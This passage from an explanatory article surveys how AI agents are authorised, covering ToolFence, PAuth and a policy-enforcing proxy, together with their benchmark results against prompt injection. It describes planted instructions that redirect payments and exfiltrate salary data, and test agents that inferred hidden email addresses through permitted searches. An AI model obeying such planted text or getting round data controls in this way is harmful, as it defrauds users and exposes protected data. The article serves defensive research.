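Checking tokens more often wouldn't help here, because every check would give the same result. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for calls and online meetings, argued in its formal response to NIST for judging authorisation continuously, using signals from the context and the agent's behaviour. That might catch an agent that suddenly reads a thousand invoices, but one that reads a single invoice and drafts a single email would look normal. Pindrop also proposed a "delegation provenance chain" to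 trace an agent's actions back to a person's approval. This would help with investigating the leak but wouldn't prevent it.

Another commenter, from the security company Hushmesh, doubted that existing identity systems were the right foundation. A token depends on factors outside the protocol, such as who runs the authorization server and how they protect its keys. When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust all the others' arrangements. Hushmesh wants new cryptographic identifiers that would make those arrangements verifiable. It has spent several years developing them, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

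Fisher and Galluzzo claim less for existing standards than this criticism implies. They call the standards a starting point that will have to evolve. They argue that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens meant for one recipient, and that neglecting to do so will bring back weaknesses that security teams have spent decades trying to remove. They also consider safeguards built only into the model insufficient for now.

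The incidents so far mostly support them. PocketOS lost its database through an old token with broad permissions, stored in a readable file. A better way of judging the agent's purpose would have addressed that problem only indirectly. A company that waits for a new identity architecture leaves such tokens in place.

But the commenters are right that the standards don't fully cover changing context or an agent's intent, which NIST had already asked about in its February concept paper. RAR can tie a permission to one invoice, and a policy service can refuse an email after an agent has read a confidential note, if the company supplies that history with the request. Software can also compare an agent's later steps with its flight plan, although a plan approved at 10:00 may not allow for what the agent learns at 10:05.

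None of these standards specifies how to turn the clerk's request into the right rule. Someone has to decide that "find out whether we've paid this" includes the payment date but not the internal note, then make the same kind of decision for the next request. Some research systems try to automate this by deriving the permissions from the task.

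## Research systems that turn a task description into enforced permissions

When a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, the request determines who should get the money, how much and how many times. A list of permitted tools contains none of these limits, so an agent allowed to call send_money(recipient, amount) can send any sum to anyone.

An attacker can therefore succeed without making the agent use an unexpected tool. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay the account named in a bill, but an instruction planted in another message gives a different account number. The agent uses the expected payment tool and sends the expected amount, but the money goes to the attacker. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, has 629 valid pairings of a task with an attack. In 85 of them, the attack needs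 only tools that the task already uses, so filtering out whole tools can't stop it.

Narrower token scopes don't fully solve the problem. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that separate permissions for every recipient and amount would be too numerous to manage. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives permission, as in "pay a quarter of my Citi balance". Even Rich Authorization Requests, which can name a single invoice, need the value in advance.

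### ToolFence: a plan with limits on each argument

ToolFence derives its rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything else:

1. **Record the tools.** The software that runs the agent keeps a reviewed record of each tool's arguments, its effect (such as reading, paying or deleting), and which arguments are sensitive. Outsiders' descriptions of the tools may reach the agent, but not this record.
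2. **Compile the request.** A separate model call receives only the user's request and the reviewed record. Planted text in an email or web page can't influence it, because it never receives that text.
3. **Produce a plan.** The plan lists the permitted tools and says where each argument must come from. A sensitive value must appear in the request itself or in a named field of a named tool's output, such as the account number in the bill. The agent can choose harmless arguments freely.
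4. **Check each call.** A monitor, which is ordinary software with no model in it, compares the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left with the plan. If everything matches, the call runs.
5. **Review missing steps.** If the agent needs a step that the plan omits, another isolated model call decides whether the request justifies it. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it.

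For a request to pay $100 to BillPay, the plan contains this permission:

send_money: recipient = BillPay (from the request); amount = 100 (from the request); uses = 1

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| send_money(BillPay, 100) | Runs |
| send_money(Mallory, 100) | Refused, because the recipient doesn't match |
| send_money(BillPay, 100), a second time | Refused, because the plan allows one payment |

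A tool's output may well contain the name Mallory. The monitor stores such output as data, which can supply a value where the plan calls for one but can never create a permission. ToolFence also limits the mistakes the compiling model can make. For example, it takes each tool's effect from the reviewed record, so the model can't label a payment as a harmless read.

#### Test results

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four sets of attacks. These are the results for agents running Qwen3-max:

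| Test | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: ToolFence | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | Tasks completed without an attack: ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions planted in tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB: planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
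| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time per case from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier system that writes a program for each task and tracks where every value came from, averaged 81.7 seconds. Most of ToolFence's checks don't need a model, which limits the delay.

In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument checks raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review of missing steps barely changed security, but it cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than the 40.1% completed with no defence.

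These results are encouraging, but the researchers fixed the attacks in advance, so the attacks did not adapt to ToolFence. In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads false information across several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad.

### PAuth: each service works out the call it should receive

ToolFence puts its check between the agent and its tools. Sharma and colleagues' PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization) has the services themselves do the checking. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

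The user signs the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive the text. A model at Chase translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Chase never runs this program. Ordinary software extracts from it the one call Chase should expect, which the researchers call a slice:

transfer(from the user's Chase account, to Citi, Citi balance ÷ 4), if Citi balance > 1,000

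Chase also needs a balance it can trust, because the agent carries it from Citi to Chase. Citi therefore signs the balance together with a record of the call that produced it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. It asks the user before paying $301 to Citi or $300 to anyone else.

PAuth makes strong assumptions. The request must be unambiguous, and the user must review it carefully. Each service must have a model that translates the request correctly, and must report its own data truthfully. Every participating service also receives the whole request, so if a user asks an agent to pay a clinic and email a relative about the diagnosis, the bank receives both instructions.

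The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 forbidden calls that changed an argument, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It let 71 of the tasks through without prompting the user when they had their original wording, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones.

"Stopped" means PAuth asked the user, so a tired user could still approve a harmful call. These questions are meant to be rare enough to get proper attention. Without PAuth, a user who wanted the same assurance would have to check every call, and 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls. The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own translations.

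### A trusted boundary with hand-written rules

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also puts the check outside the model, but people write the rules in advance. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system.

The owner of a data source writes a policy that limits what any agent may do with it. Whoever builds an agent can add a second policy, but it can only tighten the owner's limits. A proxy between the agent and the service holds the service's credential and applies both policies. It can refuse a call, hold it for an outside decision, or narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one project.

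Unlike ToolFence and PAuth, the proxy also edits the response. It can remove whole records, delete fields or mask passwords before the response reaches the model. The model can't leak values it never receives, although it may still be able to guess them.

The protection depends on every call passing through the proxy, and on the proxy correctly identifying the agent and translating each call into the policy's terms. The owner's policy must also match what the organisation wants.

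Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. The table combines results for four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers used another model to judge the results in the last two rows.

| Outcome | No data-handling rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt and the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
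| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules made the agents reveal much less in their answers, but protected data reached the models almost as often as before. With the proxy, the share of trials with any of the three security failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. When the researchers gave each family of similar scenarios equal weight, the reduction was 41 percentage points. The proxy also remained effective against a model that reworded its requests after each reply, but nobody had told that model how the proxy worked.

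Some of the lost work was intentional, because 12 of the 71 tasks required an action that the policy blocked or held for approval. But agents finished only 72% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy was meant to narrow the exchange and let it proceed. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

| | ToolFence | PAuth | Trusted boundary |
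|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A model, for each request | A model at each service, for each request | People, in advance |
| Where the check runs | Between the agent and its tools | At the service | Between the agent and the service |
| A call outside the rules | Refused, or reviewed by another model | The service asks the user | Refused, narrowed or held |
| Edits the response | No | No | Yes |

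### Vague requests and wrong rules

Many ordinary requests leave out a detail that a rule needs. One of the original PAuth tasks told the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, and the rewritten version named the two channels. Another original task asked for a calendar reminder to book a table but gave no time.

An agent can fill in such details before it submits the task. If the request refers to the third email address in a contacts file, the agent can look up the address and show the user the completed text to sign. This is convenient, but PAuth otherwise treats the agent as untrusted, and here the agent proposes the sensitive value. If it copies the wrong address, only the user can catch the mistake.

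Even a clear request can produce a wrong rule. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will nearly always block legitimate calls, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. The argument is convincing for planted account numbers, but less so for ordinary misreadings, since the agent and the service may run similar models and misread the request in the same way.

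An example from the PAuth paper shows how a rule could allow the wrong action or block the right one. A user who has moved house asks the agent to update the rent payment and to refund $10 that a friend just sent. PAuth's rule for the refund selects the first recent incoming payment of exactly $10, so if two people had each sent $10, it could approve a refund to the wrong person. The rule for the rent looks for an existing payment to the new landlord, but the existing payment would normally go to the old landlord, so the rule might block the update. Two of the researchers checked the rules for all 100 tasks by hand and judged them correct, which suggests that such problems are easy to miss.

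A rule can also correctly trace a value to its source and still allow fraud. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, ToolFence accepted five of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from a banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, checking its origin could not have exposed the fraud.

Finally, a written policy can be correct while the credential issued under it omits some of the policy's limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy limits both the content and the recipient, but the software issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would let the agent send anything to Bob. Some component still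 has to check the recipient and the content before the message is sent.

### Steps that nobody can foresee

An agent often can't determine which files or tools it needs until it starts work, so a fixed plan will sometimes omit a legitimate step. ToolFence had a lower completion rate without its review of missing steps, which suggests how much these omissions can reduce task completion.

An agent can't practically ignore every instruction in outside text either. When an agent logs in to a website, the site may email a one-time code and instruct the agent to enter it on the next page. The agent has to follow that instruction to finish the job.

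Zhou and Zhang suggest separating information that settles a choice within an existing permission from information that would extend the permission. If a user allows an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner company, the agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a recipient, so somebody with the authority to add one has to agree. To apply this distinction, software has to track where each piece of information came from, even after the agent has summarised it.

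They also argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. An agent could prepare the report on the company's own computers or send the records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for and still expose far more than the task requires. The agent should therefore look for an adequate plan that satisfies

permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions already granted

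and request more only if it can't find one. To compare plans, it may need limited permission to explore first.

Follow-up requests make it harder to set permissions safely because the agent has usually read untrusted text by then. In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, software could clear the agent's context when the developer asks for a summary, and derive new permissions from that request alone. That would be secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned. Deriving new permissions safely while keeping that context remains an open problem.

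### Agents that click and type

ToolFence, PAuth and the trusted boundary all rely on tools with named arguments. When an agent operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, there is no send_money call to inspect. The same click might submit a payment on one page and close a window on another, so Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write permissions for individual clicks and keystrokes.

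A system called ceLLMate instead checks the web requests the browser sends. However the agent fills in a form, the resulting request identifies the action in a way software can read. The PocketOS deletion request, for example, included the name of the operation.

This approach needs each website's developers to specify which requests correspond to which actions. Somebody or something also still has to translate "order more printer paper" into rules for web requests. Christodorescu and colleagues list this translation as future research.

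### A refused call and seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical attack from the user's request to the log. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the assistant gets permission to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a planted request to send the user's salary details to an outside address.

The agent proposes reading the salary from the personnel system. The check rejects this because that system is outside the task and the proposal came from untrusted text. The agent then proposes an email to the outside address, which the check also rejects because the task includes no permission to send anything. Neither decision requires software to recognise the invitation as malicious. The log records both rejections, and the user can confirm them, approve a call once or allow a narrower version.

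The result depends on where the check runs. A check at the mail service would find a valid token and an outside address but would have no record of the invitation, so it would have to refuse every outside email or let this one through. A check beside the agent has the history, but another agent might bypass it by calling the mail service directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

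They also propose seven requirements for authorising agents, based on a review of 89 sources:

| Requirement | What it demands | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each call traces back to a person through everyone who passed on authority | A complete trail across organisations |
| Explicit delegation | A permission states its operations, resources, recipients, time limit and purpose | A shared way to describe a task |
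| Narrowing | Nobody passes on more authority than they received | A way for the recipient to verify this across different systems |
| Limits on combined actions | Limits cover what the actions reveal together | Any mechanism that ties such limits to the task |
| Time limits | Authority ends when the task changes or the user cancels it | Expiry based on the task as well as the clock |
| Enforcement at each call | Software outside the model can refuse or change the call | A standard place for the check |
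| Reliable records | People can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it | Matching logs from different organisations |

The requirements are a proposal and are not presented as a complete list. ToolFence and PAuth mainly address explicit delegation and enforcement at each call. Both use a rule derived from the request instead of a shared description of the task.

### Harm from a series of permitted actions

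The largest gap that Surapani and colleagues found is the lack of limits on combined actions. None of the mechanisms they reviewed uses the agent's task to limit what it can learn by combining several permitted calls. For example, an assistant allowed to read a calendar, location history and email could work out a relationship that no single source reveals.

Millstone and colleagues saw a small version of this in their tests. The proxy hid an email field from the agent, but the agent could still search on that field and count the matching rows. The agent found two addresses containing "@partner", then one containing "yara" and one containing "singh". Each search was permitted, and no response contained an address. In four other trials, agents worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format, then wrote it in full.

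Possible fixes include rounding the counts, not reporting on very small groups and limiting the number of searches. The researchers tested none of them. Banning searches on hidden fields would be simpler, but the proxy sometimes needs those fields to decide which records an agent may receive.

Limits on money or purchases are easier to handle because software can count them. But limiting each agent separately doesn't limit the task as a whole. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which each reserves a purchase before making it. Checking the record and reserving the purchase have to happen in a single step, or both agents could reserve the last permitted purchase.

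If a purchase request times out, the shop may or may not have completed the order, so the purchase count is uncertain. A retry could buy a second item, while never releasing the reservation could block the task permanently. Withdrawing the agent's permission stops the retry but doesn't cancel the original order. The system has to keep the reservation until the shop confirms what happened. Some shops can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but that won't help if the agent responds to the timeout by ordering from another shop.

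Zhou and Zhang also describe Bounded Agents, a design that records a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. This could stop an agent from sending an email after it has read a confidential file. But somebody has to identify the dangerous combinations beforehand, and the calendar, location and email example shows how hard that can be.

### Hand-written and derived policies compared

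People can inspect and test a hand-written policy before any agent uses it, but a mistake in it affects every task until somebody corrects it. Hand-written rules are also too broad for many tasks. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending limit doesn't mean an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. A mistake in a derived policy may affect only one task, but each new request is another chance to make one, and the rule may take effect without anyone reading it first.

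Organisations have to revise hand-written policies when jobs, data or services change. Policies derived from a task description adapt to each request, but they rely on tool descriptions that somebody has to update when a tool's behaviour changes. Filtering responses takes more preparation, because the proxy needs a description of what each response contains. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers had a declared output structure.

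PAuth also needs many services to adopt it. A service that hasn't adopted PAuth won't enforce its rules, so the organisation would have to put a trusted proxy in front of that service to enforce them.

Responsibility is less clear for a derived policy than for a hand-written one, which can have a named owner. A PAuth user signs the request but not the rule that a bank's model produces from it. If the wrong friend gets the refund, the user, the bank and the model's supplier could each blame another. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing users the limits they are approving and keeping the approved version. That would help in a dispute, provided the limits are short enough for people to read.

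A hand-written policy can set the most an agent may ever do, and a derived policy can narrow that to the current task. The invented shop's support agent needs both because its requests come from customers. If a customer asks for a $5,000 refund, a rule derived from the request would allow $5,000. The shop's own policy has to set the $100 limit, while the derived rule can restrict the refund to the order the customer asked about.
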